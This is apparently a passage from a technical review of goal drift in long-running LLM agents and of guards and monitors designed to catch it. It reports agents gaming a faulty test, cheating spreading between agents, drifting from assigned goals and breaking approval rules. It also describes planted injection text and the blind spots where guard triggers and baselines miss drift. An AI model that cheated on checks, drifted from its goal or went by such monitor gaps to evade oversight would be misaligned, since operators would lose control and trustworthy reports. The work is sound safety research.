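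Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with one long message of repeated text produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction explains little of it. Replacing the model's earlier replies with nonsense produced more drift as the examples accumulated, as though the model were copying the pattern in its own history. The researchers consider this result only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Both tests also included pressure messages, so they are weaker evidence about runs without an attacker.

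### Taking over another model's drift

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the simulation with seven newer model versions alongside GPT-4o mini. They also replaced the cumulative score with one that describes only the current portfolio:

drift(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money.

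The score is 0 for a portfolio that fully fits the goal and 1 for one that contradicts it, and it can return to 0 if the model recovers. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at essentially 0.

They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had newer models each continue from its history for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5-mini needed an instruction that explicitly covered the stocks already in the portfolio.

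In a second takeover, which involved goal switching, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-quarter temporary phase and ten quarters of the main phase before a newer model took over. This time only GPT-5.1 returned to zero in every run. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings, much as Haiku had done.

Several of these conditions contain deliberate pressure, so they cannot be evidence about unattacked runs.

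| Study and condition | Pressure against the goal | Use as evidence about unattacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues: baseline | No | Limited, as it sets the zero point of the score |
| Arike: pressure, with or without goal switching | Yes | None |
| Arike: goal switching alone | No | Direct |
| Menon and colleagues: pressure, and takeover under pressure | Yes | None |
| Menon: goal switching, and takeover after it | None described | Direct, but with a chosen history in the takeover |
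| Menon: main goal reversed partway through | Yes | None |
| Menon: user contradicts the system's instructions | No, but a direct contrary order | None, as this is a conflict of orders |

One model can take over a run from another without any attacker, for instance when an operator starts a job on a cheap model and moves it to a better one. The drift then began before the new model's first step. If a guard resets at the handover and sets its baseline from the next few steps, it may treat the inherited drift as normal.

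The effect also depends on the setting. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the model ranks patients in an emergency room with the goal of putting insured patients first. Models that continued from a drifted history recovered much more often there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Coding agents also drift more under pressure. According to *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), comments that appealed to a value such as security made agents break their instructions much more often. Running for more steps had the same effect, but much less consistently.

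### More breaches without a gradual change

In runs without an attacker, breaches of a rule are easier to count than changes of goal. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that resume an old task after a long stretch of unrelated, harmless conversation. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox and to request approval before deleting anything. Much later, the user asks it to continue but does not repeat the rule.

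They ran 103 such scenarios with either a short or a long history, and with the rule either restated in the latest request or stated only earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of cases in three of the four combinations, and in 12.4% of cases with a long history and no restatement. In that last combination, the other six models ranged from 8.9% to 31.1%. Users and data were benign throughout, so this is good evidence that history length matters in runs without an attacker.

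It is weaker evidence that behaviour changes gradually, because two lengths cannot show what happens between them. The mathematics that Shen and colleagues supply also points to a trap. Suppose each occasion on which an agent could break a rule carries a chance of at least ε, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one breach in n occasions is then at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If an agent's chance ε of breaking the rule is 1% on every occasion, 39% of agents will have broken it at least once after 50 occasions and 63% after 100. This share rises smoothly even though each agent is as likely to break the rule on the hundredth occasion as on the first. To demonstrate gradual drift, an experiment has to show that ε itself rises during the run.

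The timing of breaches is more informative, and it doesn't support gradual drift either. In Cao and colleagues' benchmark of tempting shortcuts, most breaches involved agents collecting too much data early in the run. A separate cluster came later, when agents widened the task or carried on after they should have stopped.

Compaction can sharply change an agent's behaviour in the middle of a run. The test sessions in *Governance Decay* begin with a policy, continue with harmless work until the history is too long, and end with a request that the agent would most naturally fulfil by breaking the policy. Violations rose after compaction, mainly of rules specific to one organisation, such as which addresses an agent may email. Compaction had little effect on safety norms that models uphold without being told.

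### A figure that comes from a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most precise figure for slow drift, a median onset of 73 interactions. The figure comes from 847 simulated workflows in which several agents pass work to one another. The simulated agents imitate characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, so the figure does not describe any real agent.

Rath summarises the agents' behaviour in an index from 0 to 1 that combines 12 measures, including the similarity of outputs, the order of tool calls and the rate of human corrections. The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the reference. Drift counts as detectable once the index falls below 0.85. In the middle half of cases, this happened after 52 to 114 interactions.

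Those numbers depend on how quickly the index falls in the simulation. In the comparison group, it started at 0.94 and typically lost 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100. At that rate, it falls below 0.85 after about 56 interactions. A slower simulated decline would have given a later onset. Rath reports no measurements of running agents to show whether the rate is realistic. This is easy to miss because the discussion of limits refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services", while the methods describe only simulated workflows.

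The simulated decline also speeds up, to 0.19 points per 50 interactions between interactions 300 and 400. The real sessions that Ding and colleagues examined show no such acceleration, but their study measured manner, while Rath's index covers much more. Someone setting up a guard can treat 73 interactions as a hypothesis to test, but the figure does not justify a choice of when to begin monitoring.

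### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also change because of what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating, which meant writing code just to pass that test.

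Vaid found that 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A follow-up traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it. The wording changed the agents' behaviour from the start, with no attacker involved and no history from which to drift.

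Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment with the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. Every honest solution failed the test, so some of these agents may have cheated because the code showed them a method that worked.

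Within a single conversation, agents could keep cheating after the example was gone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared with the old context.

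Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads once it exists, but give little evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work. The early team experiment is closest to a run with no attacker, because live teammates wrote everything in its record.

The spread did look gradual in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. But 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of those without one, so the slow rise across the network came largely from individual agents that switched after seeing a cheat. The arrival of a neighbour's cheat in an agent's context would therefore give a guard on that agent a distinct event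 to watch for.

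## Finding out what a tighten-only guard reacts to

A guard tightens only in response to events its designer chose as triggers, which might include a neighbouring agent cheating or an agent's first write to a database. Words such as "trust" and "risk" in a guard's description don't show which events are triggers. An operator can identify them before running any agent by listing the guard's parts and working through a drifting run by hand.

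### An audit on paper

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reduces a monitor to an initial state and two functions. One function answers each tool request, and the other updates the state after each step. With μ for the state,

decide(μ, tool, arguments) = (answer, new μ)

next(μ, label of the step) = new μ.

The second function might, for instance, withdraw a tool after the agent has read untrusted text. The definition is useful for an audit because it lists everything that can influence the guard during a run: the tool requested, its arguments and the label on each step.

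The audit then takes five steps:

1. List the triggers, meaning every event or score that can change the guard's state.
2. Write down the state itself and how many different values it can take.
3. Write down the update rule, including anything that can undo a restriction, such as a timer, a special approval or a spell of good behaviour.
4. For each tightening, list the tools, data or destinations that the agent loses.
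5. Trace a drifting run with no attacker through these rules, next to a faithful run of the same task, and mark the first step at which the guard treats them differently.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a simple guard that removes a fixed list of tools from the agent once any untrusted content enters the model's context. The guard records only whether this has happened, and the tools stay unavailable until a new session begins. If the task involves reading one web page at step 3, the guard tightens at step 3 in every run and cannot tighten further when an agent begins to drift at step 170.

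Suppose a faithful agent does the same work as the agent in the opening finance run up to step 169, but then makes the correction in the report instead of the database.

| Step | Drifting run | Faithful run | Guard's response in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reads the customer table | Reads the customer table | Removes email and web access |
| 60 | Corrects a spelling in the report | Corrects a spelling in the report | None |
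| 150 | Software summarises the history | Software summarises the history | None |
| 170 | Corrects a region name in the database | Corrects a region name in the report | None |
| 171 onwards | Merges customers, drops a column | Finishes the report and stops | None |

The guard responds identically throughout. The runs first differ at step 170, which shows that the missing trigger is a write to the source data. One trace covers only one way of drifting, so an auditor should repeat the comparison with traces that drift in other ways.

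### Guards that follow sensitive data

In the Trust Ratchet, the tighten-only part of Silverlock's design for Cloudflare, the operator declares a list of protected events in advance. The policy lists the capabilities that the agent will lose after each event. When the agent requests protected data, the software that passes on its tool calls fetches the data but holds it back from the model. It then switches the run to a restricted state and stops work begun under the old rules. The model receives the data only after every component that enforces the policy has confirmed the change.

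Silverlock traces a nightly finance job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a short summary to a messaging channel. The report is protected, so the agent loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support before it can read the report. It keeps the two ledgers and a fixed-format summary tool. One ledger entry contains planted text that tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the call fails because the support tool is no longer available.

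In the next case, there is no planted text, but the agent drifts during the job, dismissing larger and larger mismatches as rounding errors. It still reads the same report and ledgers and posts a summary in the right format. The ratchet moves to the restricted state at the same moment as in a faithful run, because reading the report triggers the move and the job requires reading it.

This is not a failure, because the design is aimed at data theft, and Silverlock states that the ratchet does not prove every permitted output safe. Another part of the design would do better on the finance run. Each task has a ceiling, which is a list of permitted operations fixed before the work starts, and the system refuses any other operation. If the ceiling for tidying the report had let the agent read the customer table but not change it, the write at step 170 would have failed, even though the agent's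 account permits writes.

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, attach a label to the whole session. The label records the highest classification of any data the agent has touched, on a scale that runs from public through internal and confidential to restricted. A separate flag records whether any of that data must stay inside the organisation. After each access, the system updates both:

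level = max( old level, level of the data just accessed )

flag = max( old flag, flag of the data just accessed ).

Neither value can fall during the session. The level can rise at most three times and the flag can change only once, so the record changes at most four times in a run, no matter how many steps the run has.

This rule is much older than AI agents. In 1969, Weissman's *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* described a military computer that recorded the highest sensitivity level among the files each job had opened. Weissman called this level the security "high-water mark". The system used it to classify new files automatically, so if a job had opened a secret file, any file it created afterwards was secret too. The mark did not restrict the job's access to existing files, which depended on a clearance fixed at login. Schneider and colleagues, who credit the idea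 of ordered labels to the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, instead use the mark to stop an agent's work.

One of their examples has no attacker. A data analysis agent reads public documents and product prices, and the label stays at public. It then queries employee salaries, which are confidential and must not leave the organisation. The query succeeds, but the system raises the label and sets the flag. When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

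The full system might have blocked this session from starting. Before a session begins, it combines the policies of all the tools the agent will use and rejects combinations that conflict. In Schneider and colleagues' catalogue, the database tool is confidential and the upload tool sends data outside, and their rules reject that pair in both modes. The stricter mode rejects 79.2% of all policy pairs in the catalogue, and the looser one rejects 42.5%. The example is therefore better evidence of how the label works than of what an operator would see.

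Each of the three runtime checks requires a tool that can send data out of the organisation. In the finance run, the label would rise to confidential at step 12, but the agent then rewrites an internal database with internal tools, so none of the checks would end the session at step 170 or step 400. The only violations the checks can stop are those where data leaves when policy forbids it. This is narrower than the threat Schneider and colleagues describe, which includes agents that are not under attack and is "not a specific adversary" but violations that emerge when permitted calls combine.

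### Permissions that shrink as data is combined

A session label treats everything the agent produces alike. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, instead give each piece of data its own set of permitted destinations, which they call a budget. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the budget of the output is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool allows any of its outputs to do. The output keeps a permission only if the tool and every input allow it.

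Take a version of their example, in which an agent summarises a salary file together with public news. Suppose there are three things it could do with the result: display it to the user, save it to a shared folder or send it outside the company. Let the sets be

B(salaries) = {display, save}

B(news) = {display, save, send}

Pass(summarise) = {display, send}.

Then

B(summary) = {display, send} ∩ {display, save} ∩ {display, save, send} = {display}.

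The salary file rules out sending, and the summarising tool rules out saving. The agent may show the summary to the user, but if it tries to email the summary to an outside address, the guard blocks the call because "send" is not in the set. If the agent had summarised two news articles and never opened the salary file, the set would have been {display, send}, and the guard would have allowed the email.

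The budget depends on where the data came from and which tools handled it, not on whether the work is correct, useful or finished. The summary's budget is therefore still {display} if the agent omits half the employees, summarises last year's salaries by mistake, or writes the same summary three hundred times.

In practice, the guard is stricter than the formula alone would make it. It cannot trace which words in the model's context influenced a given output, so it also keeps a budget for the whole context and applies it to whatever the agent writes next. Once the salary file has entered the context, the agent is no longer permitted to send even a summary based only on news. Over a session, the guard therefore behaves like a tighten-only guard, except that a signed token can let one specific blocked call through and an operator can have the context budget reset when a new task begins.

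Jiang and colleagues tested the guard with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of which contained an attack. With the guard, the attack success rate fell from 25–68%, depending on the model, to less than 5%. The guard gets its budgets from manifests, files that describe each data source and tool. In a further test, it blocked every attack when experts had written the manifests, but only 27.3% with naive ones. An auditor who reads the guard's code but not its manifests will therefore miss most of what determines when it reacts.

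The outcome of the finance run would also depend on the manifests. A budget can cover writing data as well as sending it. The guard would block the correction at step 170 if the manifest for the customer table left out permission to write its data back to the database. If the manifest included that permission, perhaps because the report's refresh job needs it, the guard would let every later edit through. Jiang and colleagues note that harmful combinations of permitted calls can arise in ordinary work, without obvious malice, but they claim protection only for data that moves visibly between tools. Some of the attacks that still succeeded involved writing a script and running it later.

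### Guards that look for attacks

*ClawSentry* mainly defends against malicious skills (packages of instructions and code that an agent installs from third parties) and instructions hidden in a task. An operator can also record what authority a session needs in an optional scope profile. The check against this profile can only make the system's decision stricter, by blocking an action or holding it for review.

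"Can only tighten" here means that the check can make the decision on a single action stricter than the other opinions would, but never looser. This differs from the definition of a tighten-only guard because it doesn't restrict the agent further over time. If the agent attempts something outside the profile at step 50, the check can block it, but at step 51 the agent still has every permission it had at step 49. The profile is fixed, so the set of actions within it neither grows nor shrinks in response to what the agent does.

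Other parts of *ClawSentry* do remember the past. A risk score combines six ratings: the danger of the tool (D₁), the sensitivity of its target (D₂), the danger of the command (D₃), recent risk in the session (D₄), distrust of the agent's environment (D₅) and signs of injected instructions (D₆). With the weights from its high-security setting, the score is

S = [ 0.40 × max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + 0.25 × D₄ + 0.15 × D₅ ] × ( 1 + 0.70 × D₆ / 3 ).

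A score of 0.50 counts as medium risk and 1.20 as high. The score mostly determines how closely the system reviews an action, but fixed rules can decide the outcome by themselves.

If an unattacked agent makes an ordinary edit that rates 1 on the first three scales and 0 on the others, its score is 0.40, below medium. The same edit with strong signs of injected text, rated 3, would score 0.68. Without an attacker, the factor for injected text should stay at 1 and so have no effect on the score.

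Rapid tool calls can raise the score without any attack. Ten calls to the same tool within five seconds set D₄ to 2, which raises the edit's score to 0.90. An agent working at that speed would therefore score higher than a faithful one, but an agent that made one unwanted edit every minute would not. The increase is also temporary, because the frequency rules cover at most the last 60 seconds and, in the benchmark configuration, the system drops earlier high-risk events after 300 seconds. The system also records which actions it has denied, so that an agent cannot get the same effect with another tool, but this helps only after a first denial.

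*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At degradation level 0, the agent may use all of them. Each higher level removes the riskiest remaining tier, so only read-only tools are left at level 4.

Fixed rules first give each proposed call a risk score. A call to drop a database, for example, gets 0.95 out of 1. The rules approve calls with low scores, block those with high scores and pass the rest to a second language model, which evaluates each call using its arguments and the agent's recent reasoning. If this model classifies the call as unsafe, the level rises by one. If the model is uncertain, it then classifies the call as coming from either the user's legitimate intent or injected instructions. If it classifies the call as injected, the guard raises the level and restores the last saved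 state. Calls blocked by the fixed rules alone do not change the level.

Asking a judge to choose between legitimate intent and injection works badly for drift. When the finance agent corrects a region name in the database, the user didn't intend the change and nobody injected it. The judge will probably choose legitimate intent, because the correction looks like part of the job. The earlier judgement of whether the call is safe is more likely to catch drift, because it doesn't depend on an attacker. Lin and colleagues expect that judgement to matter even without an attacker, and state that agents can produce unsafe actions even from clean input. But a judge that sees each edit with only the recent reasoning may accept two hundred edits one by one.

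The system is also not strictly tighten-only. The level falls by one after a set number of safe actions in a row, which is five in Lin and colleagues' example. If two unsafe calls have raised it to 2, ten safe actions bring it back to 0. An action counts as safe if the checks found no violation, so a drifting agent's edits help it regain lost tools as long as they pass the checks.

In tests on tasks with safety risks, the system reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38% on average compared with an unprotected agent. That average combines runs under five types of attack with runs without an attack, so we can infer little about drift from it.

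### Which kinds of drift reach a trigger

These designs use three kinds of triggers. Some are access events, such as reading a protected table. Others are signatures of an attack, such as injected text or a command that resembles sabotage. The rest are actions outside the scope declared before the run, such as a call to an unlisted tool.

| What the drifting agent does | Access event | Attack signature | Departure from declared scope |
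|---|---|---|---|
| Reads more sensitive data than the task needs | Yes, if a faithful run would not have set off the same trigger | Rarely | Yes, if the scope excludes the data |
| Changes source data it was told to leave alone | Only if the policy treats writing as an event | Only if the command looks destructive | Yes, if the scope separates reading from writing |
| Deletes emails without the approval the user asked for | No | Perhaps, if it deletes in bulk | Only if the scope requires approval |
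| Pursues the wrong goal with the right tools | No | No | Only if the scope spells out the goal |
| Does pointless work with permitted tools | No | No | No |

In the unattacked runs that Cao and colleagues studied, the most common breach was collecting too much data early on, so a guard that reacts to access events should catch a fair amount of drift. How much it catches depends on how sensitive the data required for the task is. If the task needs only internal data and a drifting agent opens a restricted file, the session label distinguishes that run from a faithful one. If the task requires one confidential record, the label is already at confidential and doesn't change when the agent reads ten thousand more.

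Attack signatures are the least useful group here, because a run without an attacker contains nothing planted for them to match. They can still fire when an honest agent does something that resembles an attack, most obviously bulk deletion, which is also one of the more damaging cases. But the alarm will probably mislead whoever investigates it into looking for an intruder.

Checking an agent's actions against a declared scope covers the widest range of drift, but only to the extent that someone has written the task down. Cao and colleagues divide overreach into four kinds, in which the agent exceeds its limits on data, tools, scope or time. An operator can express all four as rules outside the model. For example, if Summer Yue had given her agent an account that could read and label emails but not delete them, its first deletion would have failed, whatever the summary of its history left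 out. When a rule is in the scope instead of the prompt, a guard can react to a violation even if the agent has forgotten the rule.

Some rules that catch attacks don't work for drift without an attacker. In the trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, a drifting model bought the wrong stocks with the same tool that a faithful model used to buy the right ones. A guard could tell them apart only with a list of suitable stocks, and an operator who could write that list in advance would have little need for a model to choose. The Vending-Bench agent that blamed its location and looked into permits for a new site is even harder to catch. It read no secrets, no one had attacked it, and a scope broad enough for running a business would have allowed the research.

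A theorem explains part of this gap. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to stop a run can enforce exactly the safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose breach happens at a definite point and cannot be mended afterwards. "Never write to the source data" is such a rule. "Make the totals agree" isn't, because however long the agent has wasted on other things, it might still do so at the next step. (Monitors that can also suppress or insert single actions can enforce more, but they too need a rule to apply.)

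An operator can turn the second kind of rule into the first by adding a limit. "Make the totals agree within ten minutes" has a definite moment of failure. Silverlock's example task has a ten-minute limit, and Lin and colleagues give each tool a permit that expires after a set time or number of uses. Such limits eventually end pointless work, but they react only to length, so they also stop a faithful agent that has a lot to do. *SafetyDrift* (2026) replaces the fixed limit with a forecast of whether the run is heading for a violation, but someone still has to define the violation first.

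A guard may still record things it doesn't react to, and an audit should list those too. *Agentao* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, treats the model as unreliable rather than malicious, and allows that it may misunderstand a policy or generalise too far from its context. That describes a drifting agent well, but the design's stated goal is only to reduce the agent's authority, make risky actions explicit and keep structured evidence of what happened. Silverlock's activity log likewise records whether each action read, created, updated or deleted data, and how much it touched. In the finance run, a count of changes to the source tables in that log would have stayed at zero for 169 steps and then begun to climb, but none of the guard's triggers used the log.

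## What latching does to detection and false alarms in long runs

Latching could not have made up for the missing trigger in the finance run, because it does not affect when the first alarm comes.

### Why a latched alarm is never earlier

Let x(t) be 1 if the trigger fires at step t and 0 if it doesn't. Without latching, the alarm is on at step t only when x(t) = 1. With latching, the alarm is on when

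max( x(1), x(2), …, x(t) ) = 1.

Both alarms stay off until the trigger first fires, which is the first step where x is 1, and both come on at that step. The restrictions that follow an alarm may change what the agent does next, but they cannot affect the first alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines its monitor in this latched form, and its trigger fires when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold.

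Latching can still help a person find out sooner. If the trigger fires only at step 170 and the operator looks at step 200, the alarm will still be on only if it is latched.

### What accumulating state adds

Suppose a guard raises an alarm whenever a single step changes more than 50 rows of a database, and a drifting agent changes three rows per step. The alarm never goes off, with or without latching. If the guard instead counts all the rows changed so far, the total reaches 51 at the seventeenth step and the alarm goes off.

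Latching a record can help in the same way if a later rule uses it, though latching the final alarm doesn't improve detection. For example, Schneider and colleagues use a session label to block an upload after the agent has read salary data. If the label reset after ten steps, the agent could upload the file on the eleventh, so latching the label improves detection.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared two monitors on 1,002 agent runs with deliberately introduced faults, such as loops, tool errors and changes of goal. One monitor added up how surprising each step was, and the other judged each step separately. The accumulating monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when three steps or fewer remained after the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The two monitors also scored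 individual steps differently, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap, but the gap widens with more steps after the fault, as it would if accumulation were helping.

Accumulating evidence over a run doesn't always raise an alarm earlier. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, used a second model to score each step of a run and combined the scores into a running measure of evidence that the final answer would be wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, their method halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, against at least 6.8 for the alternatives. Schirmer and colleagues compared the same method with a simple threshold on the latest score and found that it caught more wrong answers, but much later. Their average detection time includes only the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches hard cases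 near the end will look slower. Both comparisons concern wrong answers to mathematics problems, so they are only indirect evidence about drift.

### How false alarms build up

The cost of latching falls on faithful runs. If the trigger fires by mistake with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that a faithful run of n steps ends up wrongly restricted is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

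This is the same arithmetic by which a constant risk of breaking a rule adds up over many occasions. With p = 0.001, it gives these results:

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average steps in alarm, without latching | Average steps in alarm, with latching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 400 | 33% | 0.4 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 4,008 |

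Latching makes the restriction from a false alarm last much longer, though it doesn't make a first false alarm more likely. In a run of 1,000 steps, the agent spends an average of 368 steps wrongly restricted, compared with one step if the alarm can clear. To keep the chance of a wrongly restricted run at 1%, the operator would need a trigger that misfires about once in 100,000 steps.

The steps of a real run are not independent. If false alarms always came in solid blocks of ten steps, the 63% would fall to about 9.5%, because there would be only 100 separate chances for one to start. Access-based guards tighten in every run whose task requires the protected data, so chance hardly matters for them.

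An operator can avoid the formula by setting the threshold from whole runs. As Sadhuka and colleagues point out, a score exceeds a threshold at some step exactly when the run's highest score exceeds that threshold. The operator can therefore collect faithful runs, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only a permitted share of faithful runs would exceed. With their procedure, the operator needs at least 299 faithful runs to limit false alarms to 1% of runs with 95% confidence.

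The sample used to set the threshold has to resemble the runs the guard will later monitor. When Dubey set a monitor's threshold on healthy runs of one model and moved it to another model doing the same tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. The sample runs should also be about as long as the monitored ones, since the score may go higher in 1,000 steps than in 50.

### An exception to the growth with length

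Some kinds of evidence have a false-alarm limit that holds for a run of any length. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each step that the agent is drifting. The odds are such that the gambler gains nothing on average while the agent stays on task, and the gambler can never owe money. If M(t) is the gambler's money after step t, then

M(0) = 1 and M(t) ≥ 0,

average of M(t+1), given everything up to step t ≤ M(t).

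The second line makes M a supermartingale, which is a quantity that is never expected to rise, whatever has happened so far. If the average always equals M(t), it is also a martingale. For any such M that starts at 1 and cannot be negative, Ville's inequality states that

P( M(t) ≥ b at any step t ) ≤ 1/b.

If the guard raises its alarm when M reaches 100, at most 1% of faithful runs will ever have a false alarm, even if they last a million steps. The steps don't have to be independent. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents this result as an extension of that inequality to all times at once.

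Suppose each gambler stops on reaching $100. The bets never gain money on average, so the average final sum is at most the starting $1. If a share q of gamblers reach $100, they alone contribute at least $100q to that average, so 100q ≤ 1 and q is at most 1%.

As an example, suppose a faithful agent writes outside the report in 1% of its steps and a drifting agent does so in 10%. The guard multiplies M by 10 after each such write (0.10/0.01) and by about 0.91 after any other step (0.90/0.99). On a faithful run the average multiplier is

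0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1,

so M is a martingale. Two outside writes in the first two steps would already take it to 100.

The drawback is a longer detection delay when drift starts late. M shrinks by about 9% after each quiet step, so after 1,000 faithful steps it is usually close to zero, far below the alarm threshold. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a way to reduce this delay. The gambler places a new bet at every step, with starting stakes that add up to no more than $1. The 1% limit still holds, and the delay typically grows only with the logarithm of the step at which drift starts. The table gives rough delays for this example, with a stake of 1/(j(j+1)) on the bet that starts at step j. In the last column, the guard raises its alarm when any single bet reaches $100. It would raise the alarm somewhat earlier if it added the bets together.

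| Drift starts at step | Delay with one bet from the start | Delay with a new bet at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 steps | 37 steps |
| 101 | 81 steps | 86 steps |
| 1,001 | 526 steps | 128 steps |

Shin and colleagues mostly use a weaker criterion, the average number of steps before a false alarm. This lets a detector react to late drift as quickly as to early drift, but it suits a latched guard badly. A trigger with a 0.001 chance of a false alarm at each step runs for 1,000 steps on average before its first one, yet it still restricts 63% of faithful runs of that length.

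Ville's inequality also depends on knowing how faithful agents behave. If ordinary work in the example required an outside write in 5% of steps instead of 1%, M would typically reach 100 after about 190 faithful steps. Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate their probabilities from data. When they set the threshold using a variant of Ville's inequality, false alarms exceeded the permitted rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison, though on one of them the rate was 41% against a limit of 40%.

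A badly matched model of normal behaviour can cause many more false alarms. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a paper on agents that monitor their own prediction errors, a cumulative detector raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. The prediction error fluctuated even during normal behaviour, and the detector treated these fluctuations as a change.

### Session Risk Memory worked through

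The module in Chitan (2026), *Session Risk Memory (SRM)*, has both a latched alarm and a frozen reference, so it shows which of the two does more. It works alongside a gate that has no memory and gives each action a risk g(t) from 0 to 1. Chitan counts in turns, each of which is one action. During the first three turns, the module calculates a baseline:

b(t) = 0.40 × g(t) + 0.60 × b(t−1).

It then freezes the baseline at b(3), and from each later turn it computes

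excess(t) = max( 0, g(t) − b(3) )

R(t) = 0.75 × R(t−1) + 0.25 × excess(t).

Once R reaches 0.20, the module flags the session for good. (The full formula also measures how far each action departs from the previous ones, but Chitan gives that part a weight of zero.)

Suppose an agent drifts so that its risk rises by 0.005 per turn after the three opening turns, and the frozen baseline equals its opening risk. After k more turns, the excess over the baseline is 0.005k. Smoothing makes R trail the excess by three turns, so R is very nearly 0.005 × (k − 3) and reaches 0.20 when k = 43.

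Now suppose the baseline keeps updating at the same rate of 0.40. It follows the rising risk at a fixed distance d. Each turn the risk moves 0.005 further away and the baseline then closes 40% of the gap, so

d = 0.60 × (d + 0.005), which gives d = 0.0075.

The excess and R both settle at 0.0075, which is less than 4% of the threshold. The agent's risk could climb from 0.1 to 0.9 over 160 turns without an alarm.

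| | Alarm latched | Alarm not latched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline frozen | On after 43 turns, for good | On after 43 turns, until R falls below 0.20 |
| Baseline updating | Never on | Never on |

A frozen baseline matters much more than a latched alarm for detecting slow drift and, in this design, sudden changes too. If the risk jumps by 0.5 and stays there, the frozen baseline leads to an alarm in two turns. With the updating baseline, even a jump of 0.9 goes unflagged because the baseline catches up before R reaches 0.20.

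The 43-turn figure depends on the baseline's starting value, which the equations don't specify. If the baseline starts at zero, it reaches only 78% of a steady opening risk after three turns. With an opening risk of 0.3, the alarm would then come after about 31 turns, partly because the module would count some of the agent's normal risk as excess.

The module has a memory, but R is a weighted average of past excesses, so it can never be higher than the largest of them. Small events therefore don't accumulate as they do in a count of changed rows. An agent that stayed 0.19 above its baseline for a thousand turns would never be flagged. On the slow rise, a guard without the smoothing would raise its alarm after 40 turns, three turns earlier than with it. The smoothing is useful mainly because it stops a single odd action from causing an alarm.

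Chitan's test could not show whether the module catches slow drift. It used 80 constructed sessions, 40 benign and 40 containing attacks, and each lasted six or seven turns. The baseline takes up three of those turns, which leaves at most four. A constant excess has to be at least 0.29 to cause an alarm in four turns, so the module could catch only steep changes in these sessions.

Thirteen of the 40 attack sessions were labelled "compliance drift", meaning that the agent gradually skipped approvals and overrode warnings. The module caught none of these 13 earlier than the memoryless gate. On average, the gate reacted at turn 4.2 and the module at turn 4.5. Across all 40 attack sessions, the module was earlier in 5.

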